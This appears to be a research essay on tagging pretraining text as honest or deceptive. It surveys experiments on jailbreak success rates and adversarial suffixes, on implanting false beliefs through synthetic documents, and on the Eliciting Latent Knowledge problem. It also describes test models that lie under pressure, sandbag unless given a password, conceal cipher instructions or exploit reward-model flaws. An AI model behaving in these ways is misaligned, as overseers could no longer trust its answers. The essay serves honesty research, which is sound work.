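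In tests just after pretraining, harmful prompts succeeded 44% of the time against an ordinary model and 11% of the time against one trained with the warning token, rewritten text, examples of refusals and moral lessons about harmful content. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and here included safety examples, lowered the success rate to nearly zero for every model. The differences reappeared when Maini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems. The success rate rose to 38.8% for a model pretrained on raw web text, 25.1% for one pretrained with the rewritten text and refusals, and 20.0% for one that also had the moral lessons. Adding the warning token lowered it to about 8%, though SafeBeam may account for some of the drop.

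Introducing the token only during instruction tuning, after ordinary pretraining, gave a success rate of about 30%. Comparing this with the 8% from early tagging exaggerates the benefit of tagging early, because the ordinary model also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. A fairer comparison is between each model and a similar one with no warning token. Early tagging still helped more, reducing the success rate from 20.0% to about 8%, while the late token reduced it from 38.8% to about 30%.

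### When to begin

Sam and colleagues tested the timing more directly. They used the same warning token and altered data as Maini and colleagues, and introduced them at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on safe text. The table shows which starting points led to the fewest successful attacks, with ordinary sampling and with SafeBeam.

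| Stage or test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Against adversarial suffixes | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The SafeBeam results are more relevant to tagging, because ordinary sampling doesn't use the warning token. They favour starting at once, except against adversarial suffixes, which are strings of characters that an algorithm optimises to make a model comply. Sam and colleagues call this exception surprising and don't explain it. A developer who expects determined attackers should therefore test a later start too.

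The model that started at 0% trained on the altered data for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 240 billion for the one that started at 60%, so timing may not be the only cause of the difference. But there is also evidence for an early start in the models' activations. A simple classifier using them separated safe from unsafe text most accurately when training had included the warning token from the beginning.

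With SafeBeam, models that started earlier refused slightly more harmless requests, but the answers they did give were more helpful.

Waiting to introduce honesty tags has another disadvantage, because it would require an opening phase of purely honest text, which a labeller can't reliably produce. Any fake reviews the labeller missed would go into that phase as ordinary text, before the model had learned anything about deception. Starting at once also fits the 2023 experiment by Korbak and colleagues, in which tagging throughout training worked better than adding tags late.

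### A starting configuration for honesty tags

The settings below are inferred from experiments on web addresses, artificial strings and harmful text. Nobody has published a test of them on honesty.

| Decision | Suggested setting | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The beginning of pretraining | Best in most of the SafeBeam tests |
| Amount | A tag on every document for the first 90% of training, with "unknown" for doubtful ones | A missing tag then doesn't come to mean doubtful text |
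| Cooldown | No tags for the last 10%, using only documents judged honest | The model learns to work without a tag, and to write honestly when it has none |
| Position | In front of each document and of each piece of a long one | The developer can insert the same tag before a reply |
| Warnings | "Unknown" in front of a random tenth of documents, with warnings through 5% of the deceptive ones | The model has to recognise deception from the text |

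The last setting hides the front tag because a model could otherwise predict the warnings from a "deceptive" tag without evaluating the text. A developer who doesn't plan to use SafeBeam can leave the warnings out, which would also make the first experiment easier to interpret.

Using only honest documents in the cooldown is the most speculative setting. MeCo used ordinary web text in its cooldown, which for the Australian question would pull the untagged model back towards 77%, while honest text should pull it towards 97%. But using only honest text amounts to filtering the last tenth of the data, so the labeller's mistakes would affect the model's default behaviour, and the model might get worse at handling other people's lies. The developer should train one model with each kind of cooldown and compare them.

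A model with 1.7 billion parameters would be large enough for a first test. Each of Sam and colleagues' pretraining runs took six to seven days on 32 H100 chips. The developer should test the finished models with and without the honest tag. The tests should include single short questions as well as long prompts, because the problem Higuchi and colleagues found appeared only with short prompts.

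## What a model learns from text labelled false

A model pretrained with truthfulness and deception tags still trains on deceptive documents, each tagged as deceptive. Suppose 10,000 of them claim that certain knee tablets rebuild cartilage. The developer wants the model to learn that people who sell the tablets say this. But the model may learn that the tablets do rebuild cartilage, and repeat the claim when prompted with the honest tag.

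### How a falsehood can escape its tag

A network uses the same parameters under every tag, so training on a deceptive document also changes its predictions for honest ones. A toy model with only a few parameters shows the problem. Let the log-odds of the cartilage claim under tag $c$ be

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}=u+v_c$$

where $u$ applies to all text and $v_c$ only to text with that tag. At first $u=-4$ and every $v_c=0$, so the claim has a probability of 2% whatever the tag. The developer then trains the model on the deceptive documents until the claim reaches 98% under the deceptive tag, which means log-odds of 4. Each training step changes $u$ and $v_{\text{deceptive}}$ by the same amount, because both affect the prediction equally, so each of them rises by 4. Under the honest tag the log-odds are now 0 and the probability is 50%, although no honest document ever made the claim.

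Honest documents that deny the claim would correct this. If the developer trains on both kinds of document until the claim's probability under the honest tag is back at 2%, $u$ rises by only 8/3, and $v_{\text{honest}}$ falls by the same amount.

| Training text | Deceptive tag | Honest tag | No tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Deceptive documents only | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Deceptive documents and honest denials | 98% | 2% | 21% |

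The claim is still at 21% without a tag. Truthful untagged documents on the subject would lower that figure, so the dangerous falsehoods in this model are the obscure ones that honest writers have not denied.

Unlike the toy model, a real network can learn from thousands of other claims what a deceptive tag implies, and apply that to a claim that appears in its training data only under that tag. The experiments below give some evidence on whether networks do this.

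### Disclaimers that mostly failed

Some researchers want models to believe false things, usually to see how a model behaves in a situation that is hard to stage. Their main method is synthetic document finetuning, which means fine-tuning a model on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested it with 24 false claims, normally implanting one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For each claim they did the following:

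1. They described, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true. In one such world, bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.
2. They had a language model list types of documents from that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then think of individual documents, write them and revise them.
3. They mixed 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and fine-tuned the model to predict the text.

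Slocum and colleagues say a model believes a claim when it treats the claim much as it treats things it learned in pretraining. In one test, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven and checked which temperature it used. In another, they warned the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and told it to answer from common sense. Most implanted claims passed these tests. The exceptions were mainly claims they call egregious, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

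They then labelled the documents as false. Some runs used a short disclaimer that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something untrue. Others used a longer disclaimer that also identified the false parts. In other runs, they told the model that the claims were false but that it must pretend they were true, then removed this instruction before testing the model.

| Label during training | Plausible false claims | Egregious claims |
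|---|---|---|
| Short or long disclaimer on documents | Little or no effect | Weaker belief |
| Disclaimer in chats | No effect | Weaker belief |
| Instruction to pretend, on documents | Belief fell substantially on one demanding test | No belief |
| Instruction to pretend, in chats | No belief | No belief |

The demanding test shows the model full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asks which is more likely.

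The models understood the disclaimers and easily recognised the documents as false when the researchers asked whether they were trustworthy. During training, the models either didn't use this ability or learned the claims anyway. Ahdritz and Kleiman similarly found that models could identify a bad source and still repeat its claims.

A disclaimer in a chat had no effect on plausible claims, so the chat format alone can't explain why the instruction to pretend worked there. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction directs the changes into whatever part of the model handles role-play and leaves its ordinary answers unchanged, but they didn't test this directly. Anthropic reports a similar result from "inoculation prompting", in which telling a model to misbehave during training makes it behave better afterwards.

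If the role-play explanation is right, it is a modest reason to define tags by what the writer is doing. "Deceptive" and "fiction" do this, and so give the model a part to play, while "false" describes only a claim. But the instruction to pretend worked fully only in chats, with a model that already had a normal way of answering to fall back on. Tagged pretraining text consists of documents, and training on documents still produced some belief in the claims.

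Every synthetic document in the main runs began with a fixed marker that the web pages lacked. Slocum and colleagues added it because the fine-tuned models kept bringing up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations. Models trained with the marker did this less, but they still asserted the claim when a user asked about the subject in a prompt that lacked the marker. So a tag can make a model mention a falsehood less often without making the model accept it any less. A developer who checks only whether the model volunteers the cartilage claim could wrongly conclude that the tag kept the model from accepting it.

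These results don't show that honesty tags would fail in the same way. Each model trained on one false story, with no documents denying it, a setup that resembles the middle row of the toy model's table. The training data also gave the model no reason to use the disclaimers, because it never had to tell false documents from true ones on the same kind of subject. Slocum and colleagues also swapped the people and institutions in the documents for famous ones, invented ones or none at all. Belief hardly changed, but the training data again gave the models no evidence that famous sources were more often right.

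### When the data show which tag is reliable

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) used tags with a track record of being reliable or unreliable. They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They gave each person in the main groups a meaningless alias. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, so "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" stated that xyz was Cleopatra. The tags were random six-letter strings, so the model could learn their meaning only from the training data.

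The training had two stages:

1. The model trained on definitions of about 2,000 aliases, and on five questions with answers about each. Half of the definitions had a tag that was always right. If one said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers said that xyz was a queen. The other half had a tag that was always wrong. One might say that abc was Socrates, while the answers said that abc lived in the UK.
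2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, about 320 with each tag, and on no questions.

The researchers then asked the model questions about the new aliases, counting every new definition as correct, so a model that ignored the tags would have scored equally well on both groups. The model scored higher on the aliases with the reliable tag. The second stage did not reward this difference, since the model predicted both kinds of definition equally well. The researchers call the effect implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

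The researchers repeated the main experiment 20 times and describe the difference as small but significant. The difference was larger when they asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, although it got fewer of those questions right overall. Among Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size.

The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When half the definitions with each tag were right, the model didn't distinguish between the tags. When 95% of the definitions with the good tag were right and 95% of those with the bad tag were wrong, the model relied more on the wrong definitions with the good tag than on the right definitions with the bad tag. This makes label noise more worrying, because the more accurate a labeller is overall, the more readily a model may accept the lies the labeller misses.

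Two other results raise doubts about honesty tags. On questions about names, the model did better with definitions that had a new tag than with those that had the reliable one. The researchers can't explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages. But the result suggests that text tagged "unknown" might influence a model as much as text tagged "honest". In another test, they skipped the first stage and used the words "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model took up the "is" definitions better than the "is not" definitions on questions about names, but not on questions about things like the person's country, so even plain negation only partly stopped it from learning the false link.

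### Why the reliable tag has more effect

One proposed explanation is that the first stage of training may have aligned the gradients of reliable definitions with those of the questions they helped the model answer. A gradient gives the direction in which training moves the parameters, and two pieces of text have aligned gradients if a step that improves the model's prediction of one also improves its prediction of the other. Training would have been less likely to align the gradients of unreliable definitions, because learning them didn't help the model answer questions.

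Krasheninnikov and colleagues checked this before the second stage, on definitions the model had not yet trained on. As expected, the gradients of definitions and their questions had higher cosine similarity under the reliable tag. Averaging each training step over more examples, which should reduce this alignment, weakened the effect. But it also lowered accuracy on every group, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

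Another explanation is that the model stores definitions with different tags in slightly different ways, and learns to retrieve only the reliable kind. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the model's activations as it processed questions, but these could not predict which tag an alias's definition had carried. The model therefore probably doesn't recall the tag to determine whether to use the definition, though it might still retrieve one kind of definition more easily without recalling the tag.

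If the tag works mainly while the model is learning a claim, a developer may not be able to rely on putting the honest tag before a reply to remove a falsehood the model has already learned.

The researchers also consider a simpler interpretation, that the tags come to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". They find it a helpful description but point out that no one could have used it to predict the result, because neither stage rewarded the model for applying those meanings to new aliases.

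### Teaching a tag with thousands of facts

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes the largest of these attempts to teach a tag's meaning. Its tag states a claim for the model to believe, such as that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. After training, the researchers put a claim the model had never trained on into the tag and questioned the model in an ordinary chat. They wanted the model to act on the claim as if it had always known it, without mentioning the tag.

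Before training, Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, had a belief rate of 0.09 on simple questions about new claims. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Every run used 100 documents per fact, so the larger runs also had more text. However, the variety of facts seems to matter much more than the amount of text about each one, because in a separate test with 40 facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised the rate only from 0.28 to 0.32.

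This success depended partly on the test claims resembling the training claims, since the same language model wrote both. On 50 claims from two public collections, the rate rose from about 0.16 after 100 training facts to 0.6 after 4,000. An honesty tag would probably need similarly varied examples, covering many subjects and kinds of lie, and a pretraining corpus could supply far more variety than 10,000 facts.

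The experiment also shows how to limit a model's belief in false claims to prompts with a tag. When the researchers trained only on the documents, the model went along with false claims even without a tag, at a rate of 0.56 with the lowest of three learning rates (which set the size of each training step) and 0.77 with the highest. They then added ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant tag, all answered as the original model would. With these questions and the lowest learning rate, belief without the tag stayed at the level of the untrained model. The added questions had much the same effect as the honest denials in the toy model.

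The researchers directly compared tagged with untagged training by asking the models whether invented things, such as the Ondari River, were real.

| Model | Average probability that an invented thing is real |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.8% |
| Trained on about 1,000 facts, each in a tag | 11.6% |
| Trained on one false claim without a tag (average of 25 models) | 34.3% |

The tagged model was damaged less, even though it had trained on far more falsehoods. The tags may not explain all of the difference, because the tagged model's data also included true facts and the ordinary questions. Some of the effect still spread beyond the tagged text, since 11.6% is well above 0.8%.

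The model's activations support the same conclusion. The researchers used a tool called a Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they point towards, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" among the top ten. When the original model read an untagged false statement in its instructions, the count was 1.74. After tagged training, it was about 0.3 for untagged statements and almost zero for statements inside the tag. So the training also weakened the signs of doubt about untagged false statements.

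A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, behaved differently. After training on 1,000 or more facts, it went along with about 90% of new claims, but it usually cited the tag as its source, and at most 20% of its answers used the claim as the model's own knowledge. This was a failure for the researchers, but it is mildly encouraging for honesty tagging, because a model that keeps track of where a claim came from is more likely to keep the claim separate from its own knowledge.

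### What pretraining might change

These models had all finished pretraining before tags were introduced, except in one small test by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who trained a 70-million-parameter network from scratch on a number puzzle with reliable and unreliable definitions. The effect appeared there too, so it doesn't require prior training on language. But it was weak, and the definitions made no difference once they added more practice questions about each symbol.

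Pretraining would make it easier to keep the model from believing the lies. The model would see the honest and deceptive tags on millions of documents, and honest text would contradict many of the lies. Each lie would also make up only a tiny part of the corpus. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, documents about a single claim made up half of the training mixture, and models usually came to believe the claim only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 of them.

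The main disadvantage is that early in pretraining the model has learned nothing that could make a claim look doubtful. Slocum and colleagues found that, on most tests, the probability the original model gave to a false claim accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well training implanted the claim. Disclaimers worked only on claims that strongly conflicted with what the model had already learned. A new model has no such background, so it might learn even the cubic law of gravity as true until it had trained on enough physics text to correct the error.

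Scale could help or hurt. Larger models showed more implicit meta-learning, which should make them better at using tags. But implanted beliefs were at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones, across sizes from one billion to 72 billion parameters.

### The experiment that would decide it

A developer could settle the question by planting invented claims in a tagged pretraining corpus. The claims should concern things that don't exist elsewhere, such as made-up medicines and towns, so that no other text affects the result. Each would have two equally plausible versions, for example that a medicine is taken in the morning or at night, and a coin toss would decide which version the documents assert. With 1,000 claims, the developer could assign 200 at random to each of these groups:

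| Group | Documents about each claim |
|---|---|
| Honest | 500 that assert it under the honest tag |
| Deceptive | 500 that assert it under the deceptive tag |
| Denied | 500 that assert it under the deceptive tag, and 500 honest ones that deny it |
| Meaningless marker | 500 that assert it after a random string |
| Absent | None |

At 500 tokens per document, the planted text would come to 250 million tokens, or about 0.04% of a run as long as those of Sam and colleagues. After training, the developer would run the model under the honest tag and measure the average probability it gives to the claims in each group. The leakage from the deceptive tag is then

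$$L=\frac{p_{\text{deceptive}}-p_{\text{absent}}}{p_{\text{honest}}-p_{\text{absent}}}$$

If the model assigns a probability of 50% to the absent claims, 90% to the honest ones and 60% to the deceptive ones, the leakage is 10/40, or 25%. A leakage of 1 would mean that the deceptive text raised the model's belief as much as the honest text did, despite its tag, and 0 would mean that it didn't raise it at all. A value below 0 would be the most interesting result, because the model would have learned to treat a deceptive writer's claims as evidence for the opposite.

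The meaningless marker shows whether any string at the start of a document would have worked as well as the tags. If the claims tagged honest don't score clearly higher than the claims absent from training, 500 documents were too few and the test should be repeated with more. The developer should also test the model without a tag, and again after chat training, since Slocum and colleagues saw beliefs from tagged documents appear in ordinary conversation.

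*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that measurement is the main difficulty in this field because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than well-defined beliefs. The tests should therefore combine direct questions about each claim with tasks that depend on the claim without naming it, such as writing a patient's daily schedule. These tests would not show whether the honest tag helps with questions that no document answers. That depends on whether models learn a general idea of a truthful writer (the truthful-persona hypothesis).

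The main obstacle is the amount of computation pretraining needs, which Anthropic gives as the reason earlier studies of planted documents tended to be small. A first step that needs less computation would be to fine-tune an existing model on a few thousand varied claims, half tagged "true" and half tagged "false", and then add new claims that are all tagged "false". That would repeat the disclaimer test of Slocum and colleagues with tags the model has had a reason to learn.

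A developer could use the result to decide what to do with the lies in the corpus. If claims leak only when no honest document denies them, the developer can add denials or delete those claims. If denied claims also leak, and the deceptive tag does no better than a random string, deleting deceptive text is safer than tagging it, even if the model loses some knowledge.

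## Whether the honest tag works on questions nobody could label

Developers would most like honest answers to questions that no labeller could settle, such as whether a program the model has just written contains a security hole that reviewers would miss. No training document answers that question, so the model's reply depends on what it has learned the honest tag to mean. At least two meanings fit the training text: "what the model itself takes to be true" and "what the labeller would approve".

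### Two rules that fit the same labels

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people prefer plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video would still look fine, although to predict it correctly, the system must have worked out that the diamond would be gone.

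The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to label. This training could produce either of two reporters:

- The direct translator finds out where the system itself places the diamond and puts that into words people understand.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

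Wherever people label correctly, both reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss. They differ only when a plan fools the people watching. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about language models that answer questions. A model that tells the truth and a model that tells people what they believe both fit correct training answers.

With honesty tags, the labeller takes the place of the people watching the video.

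| Question | What the model has worked out | What the labeller would approve |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Canberra |
| Does a popular remedy work? | No, judging by the trials | Yes, because the labeller believes the myth |
| Does this new program have a security hole? | Yes | No, because the labeller can't find it |

The model learns nothing about which meaning is right from questions like the first. Training on questions like the second teaches it the wrong meaning, because a model that has learned the labeller's beliefs predicts the tagged text better. Christiano and colleagues point out that any human mistake in the training labels favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake.

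The size of this effect depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose the labeller wrongly tags 2% of 100,000 claims, always for the same reason. A model that predicts the tags from truth alone can't tell which claims the labeller got wrong, so its average loss per claim is at least

$$-0.02\log_2 0.02-0.98\log_2 0.98\approx 0.14\text{ bits}$$

or about 14,000 bits in total. A model that has learned the labeller's habit avoids this loss. If the mistakes were random, neither model could predict them and neither would have an advantage. Labelling mistakes are probably consistent, which favours the second meaning.

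In pretraining text, the honest tag describes what other people believed. To answer questions about its own code honestly, the model has to extend the tag to its own beliefs, and the corpus contains few or no examples of that.

Christiano and colleagues look for any case, however unlikely, in which a training method could fail. They find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. They therefore show that the second meaning is possible, but do not estimate how likely it is.

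### Ways to favour the first meaning

A developer can use labels from someone who knows more than a reader could. In the vault example, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels what really happened. For honesty tags, a writer's confession or a deceptive text that the developer commissioned would provide such labels. A model that imitated an ordinary reader would get these labels wrong.

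Christiano and colleagues reply that the model could imitate a much more careful reader who checks for every trick a human might think of. The model would then pass all these tests but still fail to report a trick that depends on physics no human understands.

Another approach is to favour simpler reporters. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while the direct translator only needs something like a dictionary between the system's concepts and ours. But the dictionary gets longer as the system's picture of the world grows larger and stranger, and the model of human thinking doesn't. The simplicity argument is also weaker for language models, which already have to learn what people believe to predict what they write, so imitating the labeller might take little extra learning.

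Developers could also compare answers across similar cases. A reporter that admits tampering when it is visible, but denies it in a nearly identical case where it is hidden, is probably imitating a person. *ELK prize results* discusses the related idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the state of the system. But a human simulator could earn this reward by using the state as a source of randomness to choose among stories a person would find believable.

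### The case that truthful writers form a group

Optimists can point to evidence that models learn something about truthfulness without tags. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) assume that no source is right about everything. Truthful sources may still share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could use these features to represent them as a group, which the researchers call a truthful persona, and then predict what a member of the group would say on a new subject. An honest tag should make this easier, because it marks a group that the model would otherwise have to find.

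Joshi and colleagues first tested whether a model's activations can predict, before it answers a question, whether the answer will be truthful. They gave questions from TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, to Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and trained simple classifiers on its activations from the question alone. The best classifier predicted truthfulness with an F1 score of about 65% out of a perfect 100%, which was better than random guessing. They think the activations probably reflect the question's style or a false assumption in it. The result is modest evidence that the model infers what kind of writer to imitate.

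Next, they fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 164. They also tested it on 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, BigBench. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers.

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BigBench, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
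| Truthful answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA (ordinary trivia) | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO (ordinary questions) | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

Joshi and colleagues attribute the improvement to a persona that the model already had, because learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't teach a model about the climate. Two other results support this explanation. The model improved on whole categories left out of its training, and a quarter of the training examples worked as well as all of them. Training on ordinary questions didn't help, so the gain didn't come from getting used to the format.

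However, many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so the model may have partly learned to contradict the question. On BigBench its score rose by only five points, and each score had a margin of error of more than ten points. Training on false answers lowered the BigBench score by over 23 points, so the evidence that falsehood carries over to new questions is stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

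The third experiment comes closest to tagging. Joshi and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on equations with invented symbols. Each symbol had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, and each equation began with a token naming its source. Truthful sources used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful ones used it at most 20% of the time. In the training data, two truthful sources and one untruthful source used all four symbols, while four other sources used only three.

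The researchers then gave the network a newcomer's name and an equation with the fourth symbol. The network used the symbol's true meaning for the newcomer that had been truthful about the other three symbols, and its false meaning for the untruthful one. They also trained networks on data in which each of the three original sources was right about only two symbols, with little overlap between the sources. The pattern disappeared in those networks, which used the false meaning for the most truthful newcomer.

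The networks also seemed to compute both answers before outputting one. Even when the source was the untruthful newcomer, a classifier recovered the true answer from the activations 93% of the time, compared with 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. If large models work the same way, an honest tag only has to change which answer the model outputs.

But the researchers chose at random which meaning counted as true. The network learned that some sources agree with one another, and it would presumably have learned the same about sources that shared an error. Writers the labeller approves of could therefore form a persona just as well as truthful writers could.

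The network had also seen correct equations with the fourth symbol from other sources. Joshi and colleagues say that, under their hypothesis, a model could not generalize truthfully to subjects where the training data contain no truthful statements. The persona hypothesis therefore gives some reason to expect the tag to work on subjects that nobody labelled but somebody wrote about truthfully. It gives much less reason to expect the tag to work on the security hole, which nobody has written about.

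### Anthropic's honest-only mode

The closest published test of an honest tag is in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The Anthropic researchers did not allow their methods to use any labels or examples that required understanding the test questions, which put them in the position of a developer who can't check the answers. They counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it to be false, whether or not it intended to deceive anyone.

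| Setting | What the model lies about | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm Pressure | Multiple-choice questions, when the user seems to be planning harm | It answers correctly when asked neutrally |
| Password Lock | Maths problems, unless the prompt contains a password | It solves them with the password |
| Secret Side Constraint | An instruction in cipher, which it denies knowing about | It obeys new instructions in the same cipher |
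| Auditing | Its training to exploit invented flaws in a scoring system, for example by adding chocolate to recipes | It exploits the flaws, and unusual prompts can make it reveal this |
| MASK | Facts, when its assigned role gives it a reason to lie | It answers correctly without the pressure |

The first and last settings used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as Anthropic released it. The other three used models that researchers had trained to lie or hide what they knew.

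The best single method was generic honesty fine-tuning. The researchers wrote prompts that encouraged deception and trained the models on honest replies. In one example, the model was instructed to play down serious car faults, and in the training reply it admitted to having deceptive instructions when the user asked. This training raised the average honesty rate across the five settings from 27% to 52%. Fine-tuning on unrelated data such as code or web text had clearly less effect. This comparison matters because any further training might have made the three specially trained models forget how to lie.

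Wang and colleagues also tried to train a separate honest-only mode. They put an "honest only" marker before the user's question and another at the start of the reply, and trained the model to answer honestly after them. They hoped this mode would have the assistant's knowledge without its tendency to lie.

The honest-only mode did not clearly beat generic fine-tuning. The models still sometimes lied in it, and training it also made the ordinary assistant more honest, so traits passed between the two. The researchers tried to separate them by training the ordinary assistant to lie at the same time, or by giving the honest mode a formal style full of ASCII art, but neither approach seems to have worked.

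The study's best result, 65% honesty, came from models that had received generic honesty fine-tuning but had not trained with the marker. In testing, the researchers added the marker and explained in plain English that replies in honest-only mode would be completely honest. The marker therefore worked as part of a prompt, so the result isn't evidence for a learned tag. With fine-tuning and prompting combined, honesty reached about 80% or more in the Harm Pressure, Secret Side Constraint and MASK settings. It was much lower in the Auditing setting, where fine-tuning alone had reached 36% and prompting alone 10%.

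All of this training came after pretraining, on models that already had one main way of answering. Tagging from the start of pretraining might keep honest and deceptive text further apart, but the tags would still share the model's parameters, so traits could pass between them in the same way. The failure of the honest-only mode gives reason for caution about the proposal, though it doesn't show how a pretrained tag would behave.

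### Hidden knowledge outside the laboratory

Models trained to lie for an experiment may differ from models that lie for ordinary reasons. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. These models often answer falsely but occasionally tell the truth, so they have the knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned one of them on honesty data unrelated to the censored subjects. Over ten replies to each question, the share of known facts it revealed rose from 26% to 73%.

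One successful prompt resembled an honesty tag. The researchers wrote a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" refused to answer, added a comment that a more objective system would reply differently, and ended with the label "Unbiased AI". The model continued with facts it normally withheld, so a label in a document can bring out answers that the model's trainers would reject. But the researchers took their list of correct facts from an American model, so the censored model may have been imitating what a different group of people would approve of, and questions with known answers can't rule this out.

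Casademunt and colleagues also found that training on ordinary chat data made the models more truthful, as did filling the prompt with random conversations, probably because both weakened the effects of the censorship training. A developer who tests only the honest tag could easily credit it with an improvement that unrelated changes would also have produced. None of the methods removed all false answers.

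### Labels that an outside reader could not produce

The best evidence that a model can report its own knowledge comes from *Split Personality Training* by Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026). They trained an "honest persona" to review a model's replies. The persona uses a small set of extra parameters that are off while the model writes its reply and turned on afterwards. Training the persona therefore can't change the model's ordinary answers, whereas the training in Anthropic's experiment did.

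Dietz and colleagues chose their labels to discourage the persona from imitating an outside reviewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews that the persona learned from. It was given the model's replies to the same task under neutral instructions and under biased ones, such as a request to be kind about a user's essay, so it could judge whether the instructions had changed the reply. They argue that if somebody who saw only the reply could have written the training reviews, the persona would most easily learn to imitate that person, which would make it a human simulator.

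The persona was tested on a copy of Anthropic's auditing experiment built on Llama 3.3 70B, where it had to distinguish replies that exploited the invented flaws from clean ones.

| Reviewer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The trained model itself, which denies everything | 50.0% |
| The original Llama 3.3 70B, reading the replies | 72.2% |
| The honest persona | 96.0% |

The persona often named the invented flaws, which an outside reader could not have known about. It scored 96.0% even when the researchers had removed every related topic from its training data. This supports the first meaning, although they trained each version only once and reported the best result from two to four prompts.

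The persona did very badly at spotting made-up statistics unless it had been trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. An honest tag would have the same limitation, because it can't bring out knowledge that the model doesn't have.

### A test for a tagged model

A developer could separate the two meanings by giving the labeller less information than the model. The following design uses 1,000 invented medicines, half of which work:

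1. For every medicine, the training text includes patient records that show whether it works and an entry in an official register that says whether it does.
2. For 800 medicines, the register is right. The text also includes articles about them by people who have read the records. Honest authors report what the records show, and deceptive authors report the opposite.
3. The labeller never sees the records. It tags an article honest if the article agrees with the register, which here always gives the right tag.
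4. For the other 200 medicines, the register is wrong, and there are no articles.

After training, the developer asks under the honest tag whether each of the 200 medicines works. If the model gives the answers it has worked out, they will match the records, but if it gives the answers the labeller would approve, they will match the register.

The developer must also check that the model has learned from the records. In the MASK test, Ren and colleagues ask a neutral question three times, and for yes-or-no facts add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Checking for consistency isn't enough here, because a model that always repeats the register would answer consistently, and the developer would mistake the register's verdict for the model's belief. A better check is to have the model predict the outcome in a new patient's record, because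 the register doesn't help with that for these 200 medicines.

Suppose the model predicts patients' outcomes correctly for 140 of the 200 medicines. Under the honest tag, it gives the right answer for 105 of those 140, so its honesty score is 75%. If it guesses right on half of the other 60, its accuracy is 135 out of 200, or 67.5%. Accuracy alone would count the model's ignorance as dishonesty. Evasive answers need a separate count, because MASK's main score is one minus the share of lies, and a model could score perfectly by never giving a definite answer. Some of the questions should also give the model a reason to lie, as MASK's do.

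To test whole subjects without labels, the developer could repeat the design with invented bridges and court cases, and give every article about the court cases the "unknown" tag. Four comparison models would show whether the honest tag causes any improvement:

- **Shuffled tags.** The text is the same, but the developer assigns the tags at random.
- **Filtered data.** The developer deletes the articles tagged deceptive and uses no tags.
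- **A plain request.** A model trained without tags gets an instruction to be completely honest.
- **A meaningless name.** A random string replaces the word "honest" in the tag, so that the model can't rely on the word's ordinary meaning.

The results would point to different conclusions.

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Answers follow the records, including on court cases | The model's own view |
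| Answers follow the register | The labeller's approval |
| Answers move towards the register as the developer adds register errors to the 800 tagged medicines | The labeller's approval |
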